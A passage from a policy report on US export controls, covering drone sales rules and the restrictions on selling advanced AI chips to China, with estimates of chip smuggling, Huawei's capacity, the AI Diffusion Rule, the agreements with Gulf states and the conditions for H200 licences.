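CSIS argues that the change achieved little, because the State Department's nonproliferation offices wrote the detailed guidance and added new delays and conditions. CSIS reports that in January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration allowed more case-by-case review for partners with strong export controls. The administration's guidance covered missiles and space rockets as well as drones.

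In September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft. An unnamed official told Reuters that the change would put the United States ahead of Turkey and China as a supplier of drones (Kuramitsu 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*). Al-Monitor (2025) reported that the decision opened the way for Saudi Arabia's request for more than 100 MQ-9s.

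Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, had warned in 2018 that loosening the rules for drones could later help justify loosening them for ballistic and cruise missiles with conventional warheads. The regime cannot enforce its guidelines, so it depends on members interpreting them in much the same way. Once the United States has reinterpreted them to win sales, it has a weaker case for objecting when another member does the same.

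Washington eased the rules further in 2026, mainly for civilian drones. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026) removed the licence requirement for exporting drones that fly for less than an hour to most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. A second rule in August raised the limit to three hours and extended the exemption to most of the world, the law firm Steptoe explains, but only for drones with a range under 300 kilometres and without certain sensors. In July the bureau also dropped some missile and drone licence requirements for the United Arab Emirates, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*. These rules kept special controls on drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. A White House strategy published in August left open further easing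 of missile technology limits, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti's *США намерены упростить экспортный контроль за вооружениями* (2026).

The market has shifted, and the United States and Iran now account for 86% of military drone exports, according to figures from the research institute SIPRI reported in *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran's went to Russia* (Udinmwen, 2026). Most American drones went to Ukraine, and Iran's went to Russia. Reuters had found in 2025 that the United States was not giving Ukraine large drones, for fear that Russia would capture the technology. American exports are therefore probably mostly smaller drones that Category I never covered.

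### The 2016 declaration on armed drones

The Obama administration also sought common international rules for armed drones. In October 2016 the United States and 44 other states issued a declaration, whose text CNAS published as *Joint Declaration for the Export and Subsequent Use of Armed or Strike-Enabled UAVs* (2016). The signatories affirmed that the laws of war and human rights law apply to armed drones. They agreed that exporters should follow existing arms control norms and consider how well a buyer had kept its international obligations. They also endorsed voluntary openness about exports and promised further talks. They added that none of this should undermine any state's "legitimate interest" in making, selling or buying such drones.

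Support eventually grew to 53 countries, according to Rights and Security International's *Joint civil society statement on US-led drone export initiative*. But VOA's *US, 40 Other Countries Set Rules for Armed Drones* reported that China, Israel, France, Russia and Brazil did not sign. Jensen (2016), in *U.S. Seeks Rules for Armed Drones Trade*, adds the United Arab Emirates, an important buyer, to the countries that did not sign. Turkey is not on the original list of signatories either.

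Critics disagreed about whether the declaration was too weak or too strict. A commentary in Defense News (2016) called the draft "a hollow shell" because late additions such as "voluntary" had left it weaker than the export policy Washington had adopted the year before. Lin-Greenberg worried that even these mild principles would slow American sales to partners with poor human rights records, who could then buy from China or Israel. The text better supports the criticism that the declaration was too weak, since it did not require any government to refuse a sale.

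The signatories planned to start work on detailed standards in early 2017. An analyst told Defense News (2017) that by March, vacancies at the State Department under the new administration had left nobody to lead the work there. A smaller group led by the United States was still drafting in September, when 19 civil society organisations published their objections, according to Just Security's *Global Group of Civil Society Organizations Raise Concerns about U.S.-led Drone Export*. The Stimson Center argued that the Trump administration's apparent disregard for international standards was undermining the effort. The group seems never to have published agreed standards. The United States later used the same format, a political declaration without legal force, for military AI.

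### James Lewis's argument from precedent

James Lewis, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), uses satellites and drones to argue against chip controls. In a CEPA article, Lewis lists them alongside machine tools, encryption, computer processors and imaging satellites. Lewis argues that in each case officials underestimated how easily other countries would find substitutes, and American companies lost a lead with little effect on the rival's military. Lewis expects chip controls to lead to "a stronger Chinese AI and chip industry". In *H200*, a version republished during the debate over selling that chip to China, Lewis concludes that the United States should capture the market instead.

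Some of these examples are weaker than they appear in the list. Lewis writes that American space companies lost market share, but leaves out the recovery that Hoffner documents. The supercomputer limits of the 1990s failed mostly because cheap processors from American firms overtook them, not because foreign rivals took the sales. Lewis also gives no figures for the claim that tighter controls drove American machine tool makers out of business.

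The drone case fits Lewis's argument better, but the supply of leading AI chips is much more concentrated than the supply of satellites or armed drones was. Foreign companies already made 37% of the world's commercial satellites by value in 1996–1998, before Congress acted, and at least two countries besides the United States were exporting armed drones by 2016. Belfield counts only one to three suppliers, including TSMC and ASML, for many steps in making AI chips. American law or an allied government can reach nearly all of these firms. A buyer cut off from them depends mainly on China's chip industry, led by Huawei.

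How quickly a new supplier can appear matters more than how many already exist, though. Turkey was not a major drone exporter when Washington turned it down. A drone maker can buy engines, cameras and radios from many companies, but a maker of leading chips needs machines and skills that very few companies have. Even Thales, an experienced manufacturer in a country with a large space industry, sold an "ITAR-free" satellite that contained American parts. Building an advanced chip factory without American or allied technology would be much harder than building a satellite without American parts.

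Lewis accepts that a few controls have worked, such as those on designs for military jet engine parts, and says this is because the parts take so much know-how to build. Making advanced chips takes the same sort of know-how. If chips are more like jet engines than drones, a Chinese substitute should take longer to arrive than the Bayraktar did. Lewis could still be right that the controls give China a stronger reason to build one.

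## The ban on selling advanced AI chips to China

Since October 2022, companies have needed a US licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to any buyer in China, and for the first three years officials denied applications by default. Before October 2022, the United States blocked sales only to particular Chinese buyers, mostly those it linked to the armed forces or nuclear weapons.

### Blocking particular buyers, 2015 to 2022

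In 2013 China's National University of Defense Technology, a military university, used Intel processors to build Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer. US officials later refused Intel a licence to supply more processors for an upgrade. In February 2015 BIS also added the university and three Chinese supercomputing centres to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. BIS believed the university's computers were used for work on nuclear explosives.

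The refusal only delayed the upgrade, because the university designed its own accelerator to replace Intel's. In June 2016 another Chinese centre took first place in the world ranking with Sunway TaihuLight, a computer built with Chinese processors. Critics of export controls cite TaihuLight as a consequence of the refusal, but its designers had probably begun work on the processor well before 2015.

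From 2007, BIS also required exporters to get a licence for certain goods if they knew the goods were for military use in China. In 2020, it extended the rule to more goods and to civilian organisations that support the military, and named more than a hundred such organisations in China and Russia.

All these rules required the exporter to know who would end up with the chip. *Silicon Twist* (2022), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identified 97 AI chips in Chinese military purchasing records from 2020. American companies had designed nearly all of them. The army could order from Chinese intermediaries instead of approaching NVIDIA or Intel. Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion" also encourages companies and universities to share technology with the armed forces, so a sale to an honest civilian buyer might still help the military. US officials concluded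 that they could not separate civilian customers from military ones. The Bucy report made much the same argument in 1976.

The government's aim was also changing. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. A ban on sales to military users could not have achieved that even if everyone had obeyed it, because civilian companies build China's best AI models.

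### The thresholds of 2022 and 2023

The rule of 7 October 2022 covered chips that had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The processing score later became total processing performance (TPP). The data-rate condition targeted large training runs, in which engineers split a model across thousands of chips that constantly pass intermediate results to each other. Chips with slow links spend more of their time waiting for those results.

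NVIDIA's A100 met both conditions, but a chip that failed either one was exempt from the rule. NVIDIA chose the change that would affect its customers less. Within weeks it offered Chinese buyers the A800, an A100 with slower links between chips, and it later did the same with the newer H100.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Licence for China under the 2022 rule? | Under the 2023 rule? |
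|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition on link speed and controlled chips by TPP, alone or together with performance density. The new rule covered the A800 and the H800, but Chinese companies had already had about a year to buy them. NVIDIA then designed the H20 with a TPP just below 2,400, the threshold for the lower tier of the new controls.

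Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that, as a result of the correction, the best controlled chip came to outperform the best uncontrolled one by a factor of 23.6. The policy change allowing conditional H200 sales reduces that factor to 3.54.

### Chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory

China could get around a ban on chips by making its own, so the 2022 rule also restricted sales of equipment to Chinese factories that make advanced processors or memory, and barred American citizens and residents from helping those factories. Japan and the Netherlands added their own equipment controls in 2023. The Dutch company ASML had never delivered an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine to China, because the Dutch government had withheld the licence since 2019.

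China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, kept using older lithography machines. These can print finer circuits than they were designed to print if the factory prints each layer in several passes, but every pass takes time and can ruin the chip. By August 2023, a Huawei phone contained a processor that many in Washington had thought the controls would prevent SMIC from making. Chinese factories also bought whatever equipment they still could, and in the first half of 2024 China accounted for about half of ASML's machine sales.

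Huawei also got around the equipment controls through TSMC in Taiwan. Chips that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm, turned up in Huawei's AI processors. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei, but CSIS estimated in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million of the chips. In January 2025 BIS told chip factories to presume that any advanced processor was a controlled AI chip unless they could show otherwise. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule leaves factories and packaging firms fewer ways to overcome that presumption when BIS has not approved the chip's designer.

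In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the export controls. This memory is made of chips stacked on top of each other and placed next to the processor, and without it an AI chip would spend much of its time waiting for data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. This control may end up limiting China the most. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as NVIDIA in 2026, and that without foreign memory the figure could be around 1% by 2028.

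### China's share of the world's AI compute

Analysts count different AI chips in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that they divide a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of NVIDIA's H100, so a chip half as fast counts as half an H100. The measure leaves out memory and networking, so it tends to overstate the performance of chips that are weak in both.

By that measure, China has a small share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* adds up the NVIDIA, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland Chinese customers bought. At the end of 2025, those customers owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years. Their share had been falling, and each of the largest American cloud companies owned more. A later Epoch AI count, from October 2026, uses customs records instead and finds that about 10% of the AI computing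 power added since 2022 ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States.

Smuggled chips probably explain much of the difference between 5% and 10%, since Epoch AI estimates that they make up about 3% of the world's stock. All such figures are uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026), which charts Epoch AI's data on large computing clusters, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and because China discloses little.

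Satellite images can be used to check China's computing capacity without relying on sales records. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is among China's largest AI data centres. The campus has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI computing, but only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. It lags because Huawei's chips do less computing per megawatt, not because China is short of electricity.

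Chinese developers can use more computing power than China's share of chips suggests, because Chinese companies also rent it abroad. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

### Huawei's chips

In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) compare the two companies' output of compute by multiplying the number of chips each makes by the performance of each chip. They expect Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and NVIDIA to make roughly 6 million. Huawei's best chip of the year, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the computing speed of NVIDIA's B300 and half that of the H100, which NVIDIA began shipping in 2022. Huawei's output of compute would therefore be about 1/25 of NVIDIA's.

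Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by linking many of them, as India's engineers did with the PARAM 8000 supercomputer. NVIDIA connects 72 chips so that each can communicate with any other at full speed. Huawei plans systems of 8,192 chips, and *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) describes clusters of 15,488 joined by optical cables. Nobody can link that many chips to one another at full speed, so in Huawei's design nearby chips communicate faster than distant ones.

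Huawei aims to make its chips seven times faster over two generations. Much of that gain has to come from larger chips and lower-precision arithmetic, because SMIC cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC does for NVIDIA. Huawei also plans to stack processors vertically, but its AI chips won't use this design until 2030, two years after NVIDIA's are expected to. Somala and Bye conclude that Huawei will probably remain about four years behind NVIDIA in both speed and output until 2030.

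Huawei is gaining customers in China. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, reports that the two Chinese firms are set to dominate sales of chips for AI servers there as NVIDIA retreats. This is the captive market that ITIF warned about. Shilov reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips around the world because it can't yet make enough to meet demand at home.

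That supports the argument of IFP, a Washington think tank, that equipment controls limit Chinese chip production, not a lack of customers. IFP adds that Beijing would reserve customers for Huawei even if American chips were on sale. Both points weaken the case that selling American chips would slow Huawei down, at least for the next few years. Over a longer period, though, a captive market also helps improve the software for Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* names this software as China's other bottleneck, because it has many bugs and little documentation. Engineers who have to use it will find and report the bugs, and chip sales will give the manufacturer money to fix them.

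The US lead in compute through 2030 depends heavily on how much China can expand chip production. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, models strict enforcement of US controls, including those on renting. In that scenario, the United States would have 12 times as much compute as Chinese firms in 2027. By 2030, the ratio would rise to 17 if Chinese chip production grew slowly, or fall to 5 if it grew quickly.

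### Estimates of smuggling

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said for years that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and argued that the company's servers were too heavy to lose track of. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, contradicted this, according to Quartz. There is now a good deal of evidence of diversion, though much of it consists of allegations that no court has tested.

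The most careful public estimate of chip smuggling into China comes from Epoch AI. *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in, roughly a third of all the AI compute in China at the end of 2025. This figure combines an estimate from the export side with one from the Chinese side. The export-side estimate starts with the cases in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The paper reduces that total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raises it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gives about 530,000. The Chinese-side estimate multiplies the number of black-market sellers that journalists had found by the number of chips each sold in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who used no middleman, which gives about 700,000.

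| Estimate | Period | Chips smuggled | H100-equivalents | 90% range (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates are not independent. CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases, ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took much of its model of the Chinese black market from CNAS. For the export side of its estimate, Epoch AI also had to guess what share of smuggling becomes known. It chose 25% as its middle value, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and thought anything from 10% to 80% plausible. At 10%, the same cases imply eight times as much smuggling as at 80%.

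Trade statistics give some support from outside the model. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two countries' customs figures often differ for legitimate reasons, such as when goods travel through a third country, but a sixfold difference is hard to explain that way.

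*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimated in December 2026 that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted NVIDIA hardware had reached China. A standard server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million of these chips. This chip count is nearly twice Epoch AI's central estimate, though within its range, and it comes almost a year later.

The largest prosecution so far concerns Super Micro, an American server maker. US prosecutors allege that people at the company sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a firm in South-East Asia, which passed most of them on to China. Press reports identify the firm as OBON, based in Bangkok. Grunewald points out that the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, when all of Thailand had only a few hundred. As with the milling machines in 1981, a simple check on the buyer would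 have raised doubts before the goods left.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, found in Chinese government records that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted NVIDIA chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of larger contracts, and most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. Fifty-six chips is a negligible number for training a large model, but these buyers are the kind of users that the rules before 2022 were meant to stop, and even a countrywide ban had not stopped them.

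BIS responded to diversion with a rule in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, sending advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence, unless the recipient qualifies as an American company. This moves the check to the countries the chips travel through, as CoCom's import certificates once did.

### What Chinese developers say about shortages

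Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." In December 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged in its technical report on V3.2 that the model knew less about the world than the leading American ones, which it attributed to using less computing power in training. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving existing customers took up most of his team's computing power, while American rivals could spend far more on research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at no more than 20%.

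Developers have a reason to complain about a shortage of chips, because it is a respectable excuse for a weaker model. Not all of them complained. In 2025, managers at Tencent said the company had enough advanced chips in stock to train several more generations of models. But some companies have worked hard to get more. According to Chinese financing documents cited by Grunewald, Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned NVIDIA servers inside China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

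### The gap between American and Chinese models

One way to measure the gap is to find how much earlier an American model reached a Chinese model's score on a set of benchmarks. Epoch AI did this with its combined capabilities index and reported in January 2026 that Chinese models had lagged by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Ahmed (2026) reported in November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that the lag might grow to as much as nine months, and attributed this to the export controls, the immaturity of Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation.

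Shares of 72% and 10% give a compute deficit, k, of about 7 in the earlier formula for delay, t = ln k / ln g. If effective compute grows fiftyfold a year, the predicted delay is six months. It is ten months if growth is tenfold and four months if it is 250-fold. The measured lag falls within that range, so a shortage of chips is large enough to account for the whole gap.

The match doesn't show that it does. Distillation and published research shorten the lag, while weaker software or less money would lengthen it, and these effects could cancel out. Benchmarks may understate the gap if developers train their models to do well on them. Benchmarks also don't measure how many people a company can serve, which is where Lin felt the shortage most.

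### DeepSeek in 2025

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasoned step by step nearly as well as OpenAI's best model on sale at the time. Investors concluded that advanced AI might need far fewer chips than they had thought, and NVIDIA lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. DeepSeek had trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 H800 chips. The final run took about eight weeks, or 2.79 million chip-hours, and DeepSeek estimated its cost at $5.6 million.

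Opponents of the ban took this as proof that it had failed, or had even helped China by forcing its engineers to be efficient. DeepSeek's report on V3 gives this reading some support. Because the H800 had slow links, the engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication between chips. They also designed the model so that the chips could compute while waiting for data. The limit on link speed therefore tied up perhaps 15% of each chip, and the engineers would have used some of that for communication anyway.

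Supporters of the ban replied that DeepSeek had trained V3 on chips that NVIDIA could legally sell to China before October 2023, so its success revealed a flaw in the first threshold. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that V3 performed about as well as American models seven to ten months older, at a cost in line with the normal fall in prices. DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million left out research, failed experiments and the purchase of the chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation.

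The evidence favours the supporters on the narrow question of what V3 was trained on. Their opponents were right that clever engineering can make up for some missing hardware, but American companies could read DeepSeek's papers and use the same methods on more chips. Chinese models have stayed months behind in the nearly two years since then.

### What would have happened without the ban

Nobody can say how much of the present gap the ban caused, because nobody can observe what would have happened if China had been free to buy American chips after 2022. American companies were already ahead, and they have had much more money to spend. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms earned about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. With so little revenue, they would probably have bought fewer chips than their American rivals even without the ban. Beijing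 has also discouraged purchases, for instance by restricting imports of the H20 after Washington allowed its sale again in July 2025.

The Chinese chip industry raises the same difficulty. Beijing was subsidising it heavily by 2014, and Washington put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, so some of Huawei's growth since 2022 would have happened without the ban.

Prices are better evidence than market shares that the ban makes chips scarcer. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. In one case, servers with a list price of about $50 million sold for $103 million. Buyers would not pay these premiums if they could legally get enough chips of the same quality. Those who do pay get roughly a third to a half less for their money. But the premium applies to the last chips a company needs, and does not show how many it would have bought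 at the normal price.

The ban is even harder to judge because its effects appear at different times. A Chinese company that couldn't get a chip in 2023 immediately had less computing power, while a Chinese substitute takes years to develop. Early assessments will therefore tend to find more benefit to the United States than later ones.

### What American firms lost

The best-known study of these losses is *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It examined American companies whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. Around the announcement, these suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% relative to what overall market movements would predict, a total loss of $130 billion in market value. Afterwards the suppliers had lower profits, employed fewer people and borrowed less from banks. They also dropped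 unrestricted Chinese customers and did not replace them with new ones at home or in friendly countries.

Those results mainly concern controls on named customers, the government's approach before October 2022, and they measure what investors expected to lose. Companies published their own estimates for the later ban. In late 2022, the chip equipment makers Applied Materials and Lam Research each warned that the rule could cost them up to $2.5 billion in sales over the following year.

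Demand elsewhere far outweighed the ban's effect on NVIDIA's revenue, which rose from $27 billion in the year ending January 2023 to $130 billion in the year ending January 2025. Sales to China nearly tripled over the same period, to about $17 billion, because the company kept designing chips that the rules allowed. Del Sozzo and colleagues put its market value at $4.5 trillion in early 2026. NVIDIA would very likely have earned more without the ban, but its growth makes it hard to argue that lost Chinese sales have left it short of money for research.

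### Rare earths and the rule on affiliates

China responded to the chip controls by restricting exports of materials of which it is the main producer. In July 2023 it announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In December 2024, a day after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory, it banned sales of both metals to the United States. In April 2025 it also restricted rare earths, which manufacturers need for strong magnets in motors and weapons, but this was in response to American tariffs.

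The sharpest exchange began that September with an American rule about subsidiaries. A company on the Entity List could previously buy restricted goods through a subsidiary that was not on it. The new rule would automatically extend the list's restrictions to any company at least half owned, directly or indirectly, by listed firms, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025). Exporters would have had to trace their customers' ownership.

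Ten days later China announced much wider controls on rare earths. They applied even to goods made in other countries if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the value, claiming jurisdiction abroad much as the American foreign direct product rule does. Car makers and arms manufacturers had no quick substitute. Within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend both measures for a year.

The American suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended it only until 10 January 2027. The rule therefore stayed suspended during President Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, but Washington was left able to bring it back soon afterwards. The rule was still suspended in early December 2026, so a listed company's unlisted subsidiaries could buy many goods that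 their owner could not.

Rare earths gave China enough leverage to get one enforcement rule paused, but the ban on the best chips stayed in place. BIS tightened the controls days before the Shenzhen meeting. Rhodium Group still expects fear of retaliation to help keep Washington from enforcing its controls as strictly as it could.

### China's own controls on AI technology

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that it wanted, among other things, to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the 23 technologies must register in advance, as ChinaTalk explains in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*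 (2026).

The draft would restrict deploying certain models abroad but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers. Foreign users of China's open models would therefore notice little change at first. To install a restricted model in a customer's overseas data centre, a Chinese company would need permission, much as an American chip exporter does.

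## Selling AI chips in exchange for conditions

Since January 2025 the United States has tried four times to use its control of AI chips to get other countries and companies to follow its rules. It wrote a worldwide quota system, struck separate agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, set up a programme to export complete packages of American AI, and began to license some sales to China. In each case the buyer was supposed to give something in return for chips, the strategy Winter-Levy calls leverage.

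### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule sorted countries into three groups, as Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains. A few close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, while countries under arms embargoes remained cut off from them. Buyers in all other countries, the middle group, faced limits that depended on how much they bought and what they promised.

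| Buyer in the middle group | Limit |
|---|---|
| One company, without a licence | About 1,700 H100-equivalents a year |
| One country, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 H100-equivalents |
| One country that signed an agreement with Washington | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| A trusted American cloud company | 7% of its AI computing power in any one country, 25% in the whole group |

Data-centre companies could exceed the national quotas if they met strict security standards and reported regularly to the US government. American companies also had to keep most of their advanced chips in the United States. A trusted cloud company with a million H100-equivalents could have put 250,000 of them in the middle group of countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one of them, such as India. Even trusted companies could not build the largest data centres in much of the world.

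The rule also controlled model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. For models trained on the largest clusters, companies could not store the weights in arms-embargoed countries, and could export them only to organisations headquartered in the favoured group and only under strict cybersecurity standards. Openly published weights were exempt.

Buyers could have got around the country quotas through small purchases, which didn't need a licence. Thirty shell companies in one country, each buying 1,700 H100-equivalents, could have collected 51,000 in a year, more than the country's three-year quota. The Carnegie Endowment wanted to cut the licence-free amount to about 300. It also thought the favoured group of countries was too small because it left out Israel, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. India was in the middle group and would probably have used up its quota quickly.

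Two days before the compliance deadline of 15 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, and formal repeal came later. The department objected to the burden on companies and to giving dozens of friendly countries "second-tier status". The new administration also preferred to bargain with one government at a time. The quotas were therefore never applied to a real sale, and they failed for political reasons. An outgoing administration had written a rule that many American chip and cloud companies opposed, and the next administration had four months to drop it before companies had to comply.

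The Carnegie commentary warned that separate deals would leave a small number of officials to handle dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions.

### The agreements with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia

On the day the Commerce Department abandoned the Diffusion Rule, President Trump was in Riyadh at the start of a tour of the Gulf. Two days later the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. Press reports described a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of NVIDIA's best chips a year. A fifth of them, up to 100,000 a year, would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. G42's share alone would have been twice what the Diffusion Rule allowed the whole country over three years without a government agreement.

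In return, the UAE promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to stop anyone diverting the technology. It also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home. Saudi Arabia signed a similar partnership in November 2025, which offered it access to American AI systems while protecting those systems from foreign influence.

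That month the Commerce Department approved the first large sales to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. In a letter published by Meeks's office, Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren said the sales covered tens of thousands of chips worth about $1 billion. They objected to both countries' human rights records and close relations with China.

The department said the approvals depended on strict security and reporting requirements, but it did not publish them. US law normally keeps licence applications confidential, so outsiders usually cannot learn what a buyer promised or whether it kept the promise. In December 2025 AI Frontiers noted that most deals announced by then were plain hardware sales, often with no public conditions.

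Some checks should be easier in the Gulf than in China. If American cloud companies operate most of the chips, US officials can demand records from them directly. Satellite images can also show whether a data center campus exists and roughly how much power it can use, but not who is renting the chips.

Washington should also have strong leverage, because Huawei cannot yet supply enough chips for China, and a Gulf state that wants hundreds of thousands of good chips has no other supplier. The public promises look modest given that leverage. The Carnegie commentary had urged Washington to make the Gulf states stop investing in Chinese AI and chip companies, which is a much more specific demand than closer regulations. American officials may have obtained more in private, but investment in American data centres is a commercial gain and does not control how anyone uses the chips in Abu Dhabi.

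### The American AI Exports Program

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Under the order, groups of American companies can propose packages containing chips and data-centre equipment, data systems, models, security measures and applications. Each proposal must identify the target countries and who will build, own and operate the data centres. The government can support the proposals it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help.

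The programme goes further as a rule-setting strategy than the Gulf agreements, because a customer who buys the whole package gets American models and security practices along with the hardware. But the order mainly sets requirements for the sellers and does not settle what a buyer may run on the chips afterwards. AI Frontiers reports that Dean Ball, who drafted most of the order, has proposed addressing this gap by having American model developers help build the data centres and then run AI services in them. OpenAI offers to do much the same through its "OpenAI for Countries" scheme.

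Ball's remedy would preserve a developer's influence after the sale. Handing over a copy of an American model would not, because a customer with the weights and enough chips can retrain the model to remove its restrictions.

Early evidence suggests that chip buyers do not automatically become customers for American models. In September 2025 Alibaba's Qwen models overtook Meta's Llama as the world's most popular open models, and many of Qwen's users were Western companies running it on American chips. In Malaysia and its neighbours, ByteDance and Alibaba were renting large numbers of American chips from local data centres. These examples come from the programme's first months and mostly concern open models, which customers can install themselves. American companies still earn far more from AI than Chinese ones do, but mostly by selling it as a service, from data centres they own or rent, to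 customers who don't buy chips.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

The fourth attempt concerned China itself and began with the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed to stay just under the 2023 thresholds. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for it anyway. The H20 is slow at arithmetic but moves data quickly to and from memory, which makes it good at running trained models. Officials feared that Chinese buyers would put it in supercomputers.

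The administration reversed itself in July, while negotiating for China to resume exports of rare-earth magnets. In August, NVIDIA and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales. Washington therefore obtained a trade concession and money, but no public limit on how buyers would use the chips.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave another reason for the sales on television, saying he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted to the American technology stack". Chinese officials reportedly found this insulting, and they soon discouraged companies from buying the H20.

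In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20. This time the government attached rules on use.

### The conditions for an H200 licence

The January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security applies only to chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. NVIDIA therefore cannot design a new chip to fit just under the limits, as it did with the A800, the H800 and the H20. The exporter must also explain any change to a chip's specifications since its launch. An application that lacks the required certifications is reviewed under a presumption of denial.

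| Condition | What the exporter provides | Where officials would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to China stay within half of US sales | Sales figures | United States |
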